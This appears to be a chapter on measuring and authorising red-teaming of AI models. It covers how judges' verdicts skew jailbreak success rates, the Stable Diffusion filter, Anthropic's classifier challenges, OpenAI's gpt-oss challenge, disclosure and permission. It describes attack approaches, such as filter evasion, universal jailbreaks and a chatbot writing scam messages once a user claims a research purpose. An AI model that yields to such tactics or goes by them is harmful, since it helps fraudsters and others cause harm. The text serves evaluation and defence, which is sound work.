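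Overall accuracy is not much help either. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the annotator on 960 of the 1,040 replies, or 92%. A judge that rejected every reply without reading it would have agreed on 992, or 95%. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is 0.923 and pₑ is 0.903, which makes κ about 0.21. The best judge in the comparison, the yes-or-no prompt with stated criteria, reached 0.81.

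Some of these errors have identifiable causes. OpenAI Moderation received only the reply, not the request, and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Of the 34 Llama-3 replies it wrongly flagged, 32 contained a refusal phrase. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama-3. In 14 of those 16, Llama-3 had answered a request for misinformation, such as fake news.

As a result, the two judges rank the models in opposite orders. Llama-3 fails less than half as often as Llama-2 according to the HarmBench classifier, but more than twice as often according to OpenAI Moderation. The human labels show hardly any difference. Statistical testing doesn't fully protect against mistaking these gaps for real differences, because the OpenAI gap is still significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, although the HarmBench gap is not.

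Researchers can also change the success rate after the judge has finished by changing which scores count as a success. With the 1-to-5 ratings, counting scores of 3 and above gives 4.6%, while counting only 5s, as some papers do, gives 1.3%.

All eight judges gave the attack that alters the model a much higher success rate than the prompt-based attack, with gaps of 58 to 91 percentage points. So even a poor judge can detect a very large difference. The choice of judge matters most when the rates are low or close together, as they usually are when a developer compares two versions of a well-defended model.

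The study's human labels come from one person, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth. With only 48 successes, OpenAI Moderation's miss rate of 73% has a 95% interval of roughly 59% to 83%. The prompts are all in English and from one list, and the two models are small and old. The four GPT-4o prompts differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show that the added criteria caused the improvement. Llama Guard 3 ran without the list of hazard categories it normally receives. No one labelled the other 1,040 replies, so the study can't show which judge was most accurate on them.

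A different annotator might therefore rank the judges differently, but the human labels don't affect the finding that the judges give different rates for identical replies.

### Attempts at a common judge

A judge shared by all researchers would remove this source of variation, and two projects from early 2024 tried to provide one. *HarmBench* evaluated 18 attack methods and 33 models in the same way. Souly and colleagues released StrongREJECT, which combines their scoring formula with 313 forbidden prompts in six categories. They chose prompts with checkable answers that a person with internet access could write within an hour, so publishing a model's answer would reveal little new information.

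"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" compared nine automated judges with human annotators on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, a word list overstated the success of jailbreaks by 0.48, and OpenAI's moderation tool understated it by 0.16. The HarmBench classifier and both versions of StrongREJECT were within about 0.02 of the human scores. The word list's ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with more than 0.8 for HarmBench and StrongREJECT.

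StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier have held up fairly well on independent data. In September 2026, Mu compared six judges on two sets of English replies that people had already labelled. On the first set, of 400 replies, StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels 89.5% of the time and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. JADES, a newer method that breaks a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each, reached 92.3%. The team that made JADES also made the first set, so the two may share assumptions, but JADES came first on the second set as well. Mu ran all the language-model judges on the same underlying model, which makes the comparison between methods fair, but the figures don't describe the tools as released.

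Mu's second, harder set contains 330 replies, none of them outright refusals. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was right on 85.5% of them, but only 64.7% of the replies it flagged were successes according to the human labels.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* is much more pessimistic. It tests four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, on replies from four open-weight models under several attacks, and concludes that the judges were on average only slightly better than a coin flip. It attributes this to differences in the material: an attack can produce garbled text unlike anything in the judge's training data, models write in different styles, and propaganda is harder to recognise than explicit violence.

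The two studies conflict less than they seem to. People labelled only replies that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample leaves out the plain refusals that any judge would get right. For its main comparison, the team then balanced the sample between harmful and harmless replies, so random guessing would be right half the time. The chance-level result therefore applies to difficult cases rather than to all the replies in an ordinary test. The exact figures need caution because the paper gives two totals for its labels (6,642 and 6,442) and its percentages for harmful and harmless replies contradict its counts.

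The attack success rate counts only flagged replies. If many of those flags are wrong, the rate is unreliable even when the judge classifies refusals with high accuracy.

The team also offers a subset of requests that are easier to judge consistently. This should make comparisons between attacks more reliable, but dropping the hard-to-judge requests may remove much of a category such as misinformation.

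### When two rates can be compared

Using a common judge would not be enough to make attack success rates comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft set two conditions for comparing them. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. They give the analogy of a medical trial. If a new drug's two-year survival rate is higher than an old drug's three-year rate, that does not show the new drug is better, however many patients took part.

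They find almost exactly this mistake in a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues, which reported 89% success for a new attack and 31% for an established one. The new attack got 392 replies to each request and was counted as successful if the best one passed. The established attack got one reply. The chance of at least one success in K independent attempts, each with probability p, is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. If p is 1%, that chance is 63% for 100 attempts and 98% for 392. So the gap between 89% and 31% may be weak evidence that the new attack is better. Giving the established attack 392 attempts would be a fairer test.

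The average single-try success rate doesn't determine how many requests will succeed over many tries. Suppose two models are each tested on 100 requests, and both have an average rate of 1%. If every request to the first model has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries each one 100 times will succeed on about 63 of them. If one request to the second model always works and the other 99 never do, the attacker will still have succeeded on only one. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a version of this when they changed how randomly two Llama 2 models sampled their replies. The single-try rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the rate for the best of 49 tries kept rising because more requests had gone from almost no chance of success to a small one.

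Judge errors accumulate in the same way. If a model never gives a harmful reply but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies at random, 100 tries will produce an apparent success on 63% of requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes this as a particular problem for an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request. A program that uses the judge's verdicts to guide its search may find such errors even faster.

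Repeating an unmodified request is a strong baseline for judging jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B and sampled 50 replies to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was an apparent success. In an earlier comparison by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies' judges weren't identical, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone claiming that an elaborate attack works should show that it beats sending the unmodified request 50 times.

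Many of those 160 requests aren't harmful. One asks how adult content creators manage their online presence. In some categories, models were counted as failing between 80% and 94% of the time without any jailbreak, and Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the prompts were at fault. They checked the ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed.

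Even with good prompts and equal numbers of tries, a judge can be harsher on one model than on another. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of other replies that it wrongly flags. The expected rate for a single try is then

E[ASR] = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Two models that both fail half the time can get different reported failure rates from a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its other replies, the expected reported rate is 60%. If it catches 76% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its other replies, the expected reported rate is 46%, and the 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors.

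Something similar may explain a published result, cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which changing the judge reversed which of two models appeared more vulnerable. One attack succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based judge. The rates were 64% and 36% when ChatGPT was the judge.

Researchers who know a judge's error rates can try to correct for them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the attack success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its flags that are right. This removes false alarms but ignores missed successes. In the data from Wan and colleagues, it would turn OpenAI Moderation's 5.6% into 1.3%, which is further from the human figure of 4.6% than the uncorrected rate was. Rearranging the formula for the expected rate accounts for both errors:

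α ≈ (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Correcting a judge's measured attack success rate for its errors works only if the error rates were measured on the model under test. On Llama-2's replies, OpenAI Moderation caught 7 of 22 successful attacks and wrongly flagged 11 of the other 498 replies. Using those error rates to correct the 7.7% success rate it measured for Llama-3 gives 18.5%, but the rate based on human labels is 5.0%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to report a judge's performance separately for each model and each attack.

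Their argument applies only to red-teaming presented as measurement, not to a search for individual faults. Even considerable measurement error would not erase a difference as large as the one between Wan's two attacks. But many published comparisons involve much smaller differences, and they seldom include enough detail for readers to check them.

### Small numbers within a category

A test with thousands of attempts may contain only a few dozen in each harm category. Suppose the shop's testers make 50 independent attempts on fraud and 3 succeed. The observed rate is p̂ = 0.06, and the Wilson interval, which suits small samples and rates near zero, is

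[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With n = 50 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval runs from about 2% to 16%. The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), would give a lower limit below zero. With 30 successes in 500 attempts, the Wilson interval would run from about 4% to 8%.

If none of 50 attempts on hate succeeds, the Wilson interval still reaches about 7%, and a one-sided 95% bound is about 6%. So the shop can't conclude that its chatbot handles hate better than fraud. If the two failure rates were equal, a split at least as uneven as three successes against none would happen about 24% of the time.

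Looking for the worst category makes false alarms more likely. If testers make 50 attempts in each of 12 categories, and the true failure rate is 3% in every one, there is a 54% chance that at least one category will show four or more failures, an apparent rate of 8% or higher. The testers might then spend a month fixing a category that is no worse than the rest. They could check the result with little effort by running a second round of fresh prompts in that category.

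All these calculations assume the attempts are independent. If the 50 attempts are five fraud requests tried ten times each, the interval is too narrow.

A category's success rate can mislead when it rests on very few goals. In *AMT-X*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested six models on seven categories, with one harmful goal per category. Attacks succeeded against all six models on hate, nonviolent crime, sexual content, specialised advice, self-harm and violent crime (100%), and against five of the six on indiscriminate weapons (83.3%). The whole difference comes from one model's resistance on one goal, and in another run with the same settings every attack succeeded. Developers may well protect models best against weapons requests, but these results do not establish that.

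The Wilson interval for five out of six is 44% to 97%, but this understates the uncertainty because it treats the six results as a sample of the whole category. Testing 60 models on the same goal would narrow the interval but provide no information about other weapons requests. Shen and colleagues omit intervals because the counts are too small, and they warn that the percentages describe single goals rather than whole categories.

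### What a report has to state

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the attack success rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. Nobody can usually repair this later unless the testers kept detailed logs. Together with the recommendations from Wan and colleagues, their advice suggests that a report should contain at least the following:

- the written criterion for success, including whether compliance is enough or the reply must also be capable of causing harm;
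- where the prompts came from, and evidence that answering them would really break the policy;
- the target's version and settings, and what the attacker could see and change;
- how many tries each prompt got, and whether the rate counts every try or only the best one;
- the judge's version, instructions and cutoff, with its error rates on a human-labelled sample for each model and attack;
- the number of attempts and successes in each category, with intervals.

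The human-labelled sample needs some replies that the judge did not flag, because any successes the judge missed are among them. In Wan's data, OpenAI Moderation flagged 58 replies and missed 35 successes among the other 982. Someone who checked all 58 flagged replies and a random 200 of the rest would have found about seven of the missed successes. Scaling up from 7 in 200 gives an estimate of about 34 missed successes, close to the true number, after labelling about a quarter of the replies. Wan and colleagues also suggest reporting results from more than one judge, to see whether the conclusion changes.

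For the shop's fraud test, the report should explain that the 15% success rate for reframed requests counts every try, with 21 successes in 140 attempts (28 test cases, five tries each). It should give the Wilson interval, about 10% to 22%, and add that the real uncertainty is larger because the 28 cases share seven behaviours. It should also state who or what judged the replies and how often a fraud specialist disagreed with those judgements.

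The number of attempts is the easiest item to supply. Without it, the Technology Coalition's 500 harmful outputs could be a rate of 50% (in 1,000 attempts) or 0.005% (in 10 million). The Coalition also asks companies to disclose changes in method, coverage or detection between reports. A company that has switched judges can measure the effect by running last year's replies through the new judge, if it kept them.

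## Attacking a model or filter built for research

Even a company's full report on a safeguard can leave readers doubtful, because the people who build the safeguard usually also choose the attacks used to test it, and they tend to think of attacks they have already defended against. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that a set of filters cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then put the filters online around one of its models and challenged the public to break them. Within a week, one team had a single jailbreak that worked on every question in the challenge.

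The guarded model in that challenge was a research artefact, meaning a model, filter, demonstration or dataset released for study rather than as a product. Researchers invite attacks on such artefacts to get evidence from people who don't share their assumptions about what an attacker would try.

### Kinds of artefact

Some of the systems attacked are research models with a defence around them. In an article for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the winner of a contest at DEF CON describes attacking OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Another of the institute's models, WildGuard, enforced the rules, and a panel of judges assessed the flaws contestants reported. OLMo was less capable than GPT-4, so a successful attack was less likely to produce anything dangerous.

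In a public demonstration with a prize, the organiser hosts the model, and participants usually see only its replies and a score. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs such contests, reports that 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) on 22 models succeeded in a month. It hid the models' names during the contest, which made it harder to reuse attacks known to work on a particular company's model.

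When a developer offers open weights for a challenge, participants can run the model on their own machines, inspect its internal calculations and change it. In their survey, Lin and colleagues call this white-box access, as opposed to black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs to a service and read the outputs.

A standalone filter is simpler to test. Testers can feed text or pictures straight into it, so they don't need a model to generate anything harmful.

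Researchers also give models known flaws on purpose, mainly to measure how well testers find them. Suppose engineers plant ten faults in a copy of the homeware shop's chatbot, such as insulting anyone who mentions a certain lamp. The testers, who don't know about the planted faults, find six of them and nine other faults. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the testers found about 60% of each, so the chatbot has about 15 natural faults, of which about six are still undiscovered. Planted faults may well be easier to find than natural ones, in which case this estimate is too low.

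### The Stable Diffusion filter

In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that anyone could download. Its code included a filter that blacked out some pictures, but no documentation explained which ones. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out the rule from the code.

The filter runs each new picture through CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture and a caption that fits it get similar embeddings. The filter compares the picture's embedding v with 17 stored embeddings, c₁ to c₁₇, each of which represents a forbidden concept. It blocks the picture if, for any concept k,

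(v · cₖ) / (|v| |cₖ|) > tₖ

The left side measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction, and tₖ is the threshold for that concept. Three more stored embeddings represent subjects that need special care. If a picture's embedding is close to one of these, the filter lowers the 17 thresholds and so blocks more pictures.

The code stored the filter's concepts as numbers, without the words behind them, so the researchers ran lists of likely words through CLIP and looked for matches. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and the other two almost exactly. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, and the three special subjects were all depictions of children. The filter did not cover violence, so it let through gory pictures, including some of children, in response to plain requests.

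An attack success rate would have shown testers that violent requests succeeded, but not whether the filter was bad at recognising violence or did not check for it at all. If the shop had put this filter on its image tool, it would have had no protection against violent pictures and would have found no warning of this in any document.

The filter also blocked harmless pictures. It rejected 8 of 15 images of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman" replaced Trump in the prompt. CLIP apparently placed pictures of Trump close to one of the forbidden concepts.

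Rando and colleagues told the developers, who agreed that the filter was far from perfect. The developers said they had hidden the concepts to spare users from reading explicit words. The researchers thought this was a fair reason but didn't justify hiding the concepts, since people who build on a filter need to know what it leaves out. It later turned out that a plain list of the concepts was already in a public repository that the Stable Diffusion code didn't link to.

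Since then, researchers have also tried to remove unwanted concepts from the image model itself, so that a filter has less to catch. Others have attacked these methods, as in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (2023). The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) lists concept removal, safety filters and red-teaming tools as the three main ways to keep explicit content out of generated images. None of this work changes the copies of the 2022 release that people have already downloaded.

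### Anthropic's classifier demonstration

Anthropic's filters are language models that it trained to recognise forbidden prompts and replies. A language model wrote thousands of training examples from a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. A program then translated, reworded or disguised the examples. The output filter scores the reply token by token and can stop it midway.

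Testers looked for universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the announcement, argues that these matter most because a novice who wants to make a chemical weapon needs reliable help with many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

Before the public demonstration, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the faults they find. It invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The 183 who took part spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The classifier caught the harmful reply in one report that at first looked like a success, but a programming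 error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens afterwards.

The programmer and blogger Willison was disappointed by this definition of success, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. His objection is reasonable, since participants did extract some harmful information, and "no universal jailbreak" would still be true if one jailbreak got answers to six questions in ten. The strict definition suits a weapons project with many difficult steps, but it would be a poor choice for fraud, where a single convincing message may be enough.

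The public demonstration ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. It used eight questions about chemical weapons and a newer version of the filters that refused far fewer harmless requests. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Exactly 339 people also passed the first question, so the participant count probably leaves out those who tried and failed. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, so a five-day event would have led Anthropic to report that nobody broke the system. Four participants passed all eight in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

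*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes how Anthropic redesigned its filters after further testing exposed a weakness in the old design. One filter checked only the prompt and the other only the reply, so attackers could make each look harmless on its own. The new design uses one classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. To cut costs, a later version screens every exchange with a cheap classifier and sends only suspicious ones to an expensive classifier. The final version also monitors the guarded model's internal activations as it writes.

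| System | Attack effort | Universal jailbreaks found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype, bug bounty | Over 3,000 hours | None |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | About 3,700 hours | One, and one borderline |
| Old design, later testing | 695,000 queries | Four |
| One classifier for prompt and reply | 226,000 queries | One |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 queries | None in the bounty, but outside experts found some |
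| Final version | Over 1,700 hours | None |

Cunningham and colleagues also count high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that answer more than five of the eight questions in enough detail. This partly addresses Willison's objection. The old design had 13 in 695,000 queries and the new single classifier had 2 in 226,000, less than half the rate. The comparison is weak because there were so few events. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a difference at least this large in the new one's favour would occur by chance about 25% of the time. Finding a universal jailbreak also took longer with the new design, 100 hours compared with an average of 27 for the old one, but the 100-hour figure comes from a single case.

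The gain in practicality is clearer. In a trial on real traffic, the final version flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with the 0.38% Anthropic reported for the 2025 filters. It also took about a fortieth as much compute to run as the single classifier.

### OpenAI's challenge on gpt-oss-20b

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models and launched a red-teaming challenge for the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the prize fund was $500,000 and that the model could run on an ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory.

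For this challenge, OpenAI asked for kinds of vulnerability that nobody had reported before, such as deception, misuse of tools, and deliberately poor performance in tests, and set no list of forbidden questions. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, points out that this gave less prominence to familiar harms such as misinformation, and that OpenAI didn't make clear which vulnerabilities it already knew about or whether it had fixed them. A novelty rule encourages variety, but the results can't be used to measure how often the model fails, because entrants had no reason to report a common fault that someone else had already described.

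OpenAI's red-teaming challenge had more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) by MCML, a German research centre whose team placed in the top 20. The judges chose ten winners, including Holistic AI, which received $50,000.

In an early test, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, a security team at the University of Chicago, attacked gpt-oss-20b for about 15 hours and judged it "exceptionally robust" to black-box jailbreaks. In October, *Strong but Brittle* (2025), which grew out of a top-20 entry, reported success rates above 90% on five sets of test prompts. Gpt-oss reasons in writing about whether a request is allowed before it answers. The paper attributes the weakness to how this reasoning starts and ends, and finds that little protection remains once an attacker disrupts it. The two results don't measure the same thing, since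 the later team reported the methods that worked. But the Chicago team's verdict evidently depended on how long they looked and what they tried.

OpenAI can use the findings for later models, but it doesn't appear to have published an overall account of what it learned or changed. Weedon asked for one when the challenge opened, because without it outsiders can't tell whether the findings led to changes or only to documentation.

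### What a result says about a product

A successful attack on a research model or filter shows that it can fail in a particular way. Whether a product would also fail depends on the other components around its model and on what the attacker can see and change.

Anthropic's demonstration was easier to attack than a product would be. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week and took no action against people who kept setting them off. The average participant held nearly 900 chats. If an attacker needed 900 blocked attempts to find a jailbreak, and each carried a 1% risk of losing the account, the chance of getting that far on one account would be 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about one in 8,500. Determined attackers open new accounts, so banning accounts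 would protect a product less than this figure suggests.

Products can also be weaker than the research artefact. The error that released 128 extra tokens was in the software around the classifier, and a laboratory test of the classifier alone would have missed it. The prototype that survived the bug bounty refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so its record is weak evidence about a version that refuses fewer. Companies also increasingly use models as agents, which call tools and act over many steps, and a company that tests only the bare model has no evidence about the agent it sells. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a winning entry in the gpt-oss challenge, compares attacks on gpt-oss-20b alone with attacks on the same model working as an agent. It uses 38 harmful goals that the model refuses when asked plainly, so any success must come from the attack or the setting.

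An unbroken defence is harder to interpret because the attackers may have been few, unskilled or poorly paid. Total hours can be misleading. The prototype's 183 participants spent about 3,000 hours on it, or 16.4 hours each on average. If only five of them had the skill to find a universal jailbreak, those five would have spent about 82 hours between them. If such a person needs 100 hours on average to find one, and discoveries come at random at that rate, the chance that all five find nothing is e^(−0.82), or 44%.

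Participants in the bounty for Anthropic's two-stage version sent 569,000 queries and found no universal jailbreak. However, Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, with considerable effort and automated tools. The final version has withstood more than 1,700 hours of attacks, but the demonstration received more hours than that before its filters failed. A report of an unbroken defence should therefore describe who attacked it, what they could win and what tools they had. Estimating the cost of a successful attack, as FAR.AI does, is more informative than reporting only that the defence is unbroken, although the estimate also depends on the attackers' skill.

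### Risks that remain without users

Attacking a model or filter built for research can produce harmful output, even though the system has no customers. Working instructions for a weapon are as dangerous from a demonstration as from a product, and the law on child sexual abuse material makes no exception for research models. Anthropic's challenge required participants to extract real information about chemical weapons, so those who succeeded then had that information.

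Organisers could avoid this by using a harmless topic as a proxy. Anthropic says its method can be adapted to any topic, so a demonstration could train the filters to block advice on growing roses, for example, and pay people to extract it. The test would be less realistic, because the underlying model has no refusal training about roses and its knowledge of them is much better than its knowledge of nerve agents. The proxy would suit a test of the filters better than a test of the whole system.

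Attacks can also carry over from an artefact to a deployed model. Lin and colleagues describe transfer attacks, in which someone without access to a model's weights uses an attack developed on another model. The gpt-oss challenge participant ndurner reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that one team's finding also worked on o4-mini, which OpenAI offered only as a service. Related models often share training methods, so researchers should assume that an attack on one may work on the others until somebody has checked.

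Testing whether a jailbreak found on a local model also works on a hosted one needs separate permission. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence and a short usage policy, which let people run and modify their own copies. They don't cover attacks on ChatGPT or any other service running on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) required researchers to apply, and put only GPT‑5 in scope. A researcher who tries a jailbreak on a hosted model is not covered by the gpt-oss licence, whatever legal protection good-faith testers may have. It is safer to report the jailbreak and ask the company to test it.

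### Whether to publish the prompts that worked

Researchers haven't settled on a rule for what to disclose. In a study of red-teaming instructions, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods. Some released their full prompts, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and some reports mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions. Their earlier review of six well-known exercises also found no standard for disclosure. Anthropic had published all of its crowdworkers' attacks, while testers of models already in public use, or of national security risks, had withheld specifics as "too sensitive".

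The first reason to publish prompts and replies is that outsiders need both to check a claimed success, which can be a judge's mistake, as the comparison of eight judges showed. Developers with fewer resources can also try published prompts on their own models, and filter-makers can train filters on them. Companies that build on a model also need to know how it fails, particularly when its developer would prefer not to discuss it.

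Rando and colleagues also draw on the long-standing computer security principle that a system shouldn't depend on the secrecy of its design. They want developers to document their safeguards and keep a public list of known weaknesses. This argument is strong for publishing a filter's design but weaker for publishing a prompt that still works, since even security researchers who publish their designs usually give a manufacturer time to fix a fault before they release the means to exploit it.

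The main argument against publishing a working jailbreak is that anyone can copy it without skill. If an expert took 100 hours to find it, publication saves everyone else that work. Defenders may gain less than they hope, because a filter built from known prompts may block little else.

Researchers can publish part of a finding and withhold the rest. Anthropic named the general types of strategy that succeeded in its demonstration but did not publish the winning prompts. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the old design's weakness with simplified examples, one of them about a common acid. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) disclosed more. They turned their gpt-oss entry into a paper, *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More*, which describes several ways the model fails and how to exploit them.

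How much researchers withhold should depend on whether anyone can still fix the fault. With a hosted product, a short delay lets the developer fix it first, and publication then does little harm. With open weights, no fix will reach the existing copies, so a delay only gives companies that use the model time to add their own filters. Secrecy also helps less when an attack is easy to rediscover. A plain request was enough to exploit the gap in the Stable Diffusion filter, so there was almost nothing to hide, and users had good reason to know about it. If a universal jailbreak took an expert weeks to develop and still works, researchers should give the prompt to the developer and a few people who can verify it, and tell everyone else what failed, how often and under what conditions.

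## What separates authorised testing from misuse

An expert who plans to report a jailbreak and a fraudster who plans to use it may type the same words. If someone asks a chatbot for a fake courier message that collects card numbers, the company that runs the chatbot cannot tell from the wording whether that person wants to measure how often the chatbot complies or to send the message to strangers. To distinguish authorised testing from misuse, the company has to know who authorised the request, what limits they set, and what happens to the reply.

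### The marks of an authorised test

An authorised tester has permission from someone entitled to give it, and sometimes needs it from more than one party. The homeware shop can permit tests of its own chatbot, but it rents the underlying language model from a supplier, which receives the testers' prompts through the shop's account. If the supplier notices hundreds of requests for scam messages, it may suspend the account and leave the shop's customers without the chatbot. The testers therefore need the supplier's agreement as well as the shop's. Neither company can permit what the criminal law forbids, so British testers need a statutory defence before they can test directly for CSAM.

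The permission should come with a written scope that covers targets, methods, data, dates and stopping rules. For the shop, it might allow requests for scam messages in English and Spanish until the end of the month, from two named accounts, and forbid sending any message to a real person. With this scope, a tester can prove that the shop agreed to a request, and the shop can prove that it never agreed to an attack on its payment system. The supplier's staff can also recognise the traffic from the two named accounts.

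A tester should stop at the least harmful output that settles the question. One believable example is enough to show that the chatbot will write a fake courier message. Fifty more in the names of different couriers would be useful only to a fraudster. Measuring a success rate takes many attempts, but each reply can still be short. Anthropic similarly limits people who look for security faults in its systems to the actions "minimally required" to prove that a fault exists, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

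The tester also has to restrict who can read the results and delete what nobody needs. Sometimes a test exposes something the tester wasn't looking for, such as another customer's address. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) would require the tester to stop at that point, report the exposure immediately and delete every copy of the data.

Finally, the people who can fix the fault have to hear about it. The shop can change its system prompt but can't retrain the model, so the supplier also has to hear about any fault in the model. Longpre and colleagues expect researchers to report promptly and to keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

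### Why good intentions are not permission

A careful tester can limit the model's output, protect the results and report any fault alone, but still needs permission from someone else, even with good intentions.

Authorisation matters partly because the company can't see a tester's intentions. Its staff have to treat a request for a scam message as possible fraud, and investigating a well-meaning stranger leaves them less time to investigate criminals. The stranger can also do damage by accident, for example by sending so many requests that customers can't get through, or by storing the replies where others can find them. Agreeing on the test beforehand gives the company a chance to prevent these problems and settles who is responsible if something still goes wrong.

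Someone who sets out to report a universal jailbreak may also change their mind after discovering that it is worth a lot of money. Selling it breaks an agreement if the tester has already accepted a scope and a duty to report. Without such an agreement, only the tester's conscience might prevent the sale.

Permission alone doesn't rule out misuse. An employee whose test plan allows her to ask a model for scam messages is still misusing the model if she sells them.

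### The same request from four people

An employee of the company that makes the chatbot sends the request for a courier message to an unreleased version. Her team's test plan covers fraud, the model runs on an internal server, and she saves the reply in a log that only the team can open. Once she has one convincing message, she moves on to the next test case, and her results go to the engineers who train the model. Her permission covers only the work in the plan, and her employer's approval would not authorise her to try the prompt on a competitor's chatbot out of curiosity.

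A bounty participant sends the same request to a model that the company has invited outsiders to attack. The rules name the model and list fraud among the harms that qualify. He uses the account he registered, reports the reply through the company's form, and tells nobody else until the company has answered. Whether the request is in scope depends on the bounty. OpenAI's bounty for GPT‑5 concerned biology, so a courier message would have been out of scope.

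An academic wants to know whether a company's public chatbot gives more help with fraud in Polish than in English. She asked the company for permission but got no reply, so she uses an ordinary paid account, although the terms she accepted forbid asking for scam messages. Her university's ethics board has approved the study. She sends 20 versions of the request in each language, five times each, and keeps the 200 replies on an encrypted drive. She sends her findings to the company and three months later publishes the success rates without the messages.

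A user asks for the courier message and gets a refusal. He adds that it is for research, and the chatbot writes one. He asks for a more convincing version, then for versions that name three real couriers, and saves them all. He has no research question and no plan to report anything. He may never send the messages, and may even believe he is doing some kind of research. But everything he does is what a fraudster would do, and the company has good reason to close his account.

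The employee and the bounty participant are plainly authorised and the user plainly isn't. People disagree about the academic.

### The dispute over the academic

The company can point out that she accepted its terms and then broke them on its computers. It can't inspect her encrypted drive. If somebody steals the 200 messages, the company will have to explain to its customers, and perhaps to a regulator, why it let one account collect them. If it tolerates her testing, it also has to decide what to do about the next person who claims to be an academic. She could have waited for a place in a research programme, or studied an open-weight model on her own machine.

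Her supporters reply that the company would otherwise choose who tests its models. According to Longpre and colleagues, researchers have a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI helps them get into its programmes, and applicants without such contacts may never hear back. Companies' reports on their own red-teaming are often impossible to reproduce. Outsiders testing released products have found many jailbreaks, and weaknesses in languages with few speakers online, which is close to what the academic is looking for. She couldn't answer her question by testing an open-weight model, because it lacks the filters around the public chatbot that millions of people already use.

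They add that criminals ignore the terms anyway, so a rule against testing mostly deters people who would have reported what they found. This is the best argument on her side, but it shows that the company should give her permission, not that she already has it.

Her study is unauthorised, but calling it misuse would put her in the same class as the user who saves scam messages for no stated purpose. She has a research question, limits the output, protects the replies and reports the fault. Most proposals for reform address whether she should need individual permission, or whether companies should promise in advance to tolerate anyone who works as she does.

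### Terms of service and account bans

The academic's most immediate risk is losing her account. A company's terms of service bind users to its usage policy, and the company can respond to a breach by closing the account or suing.

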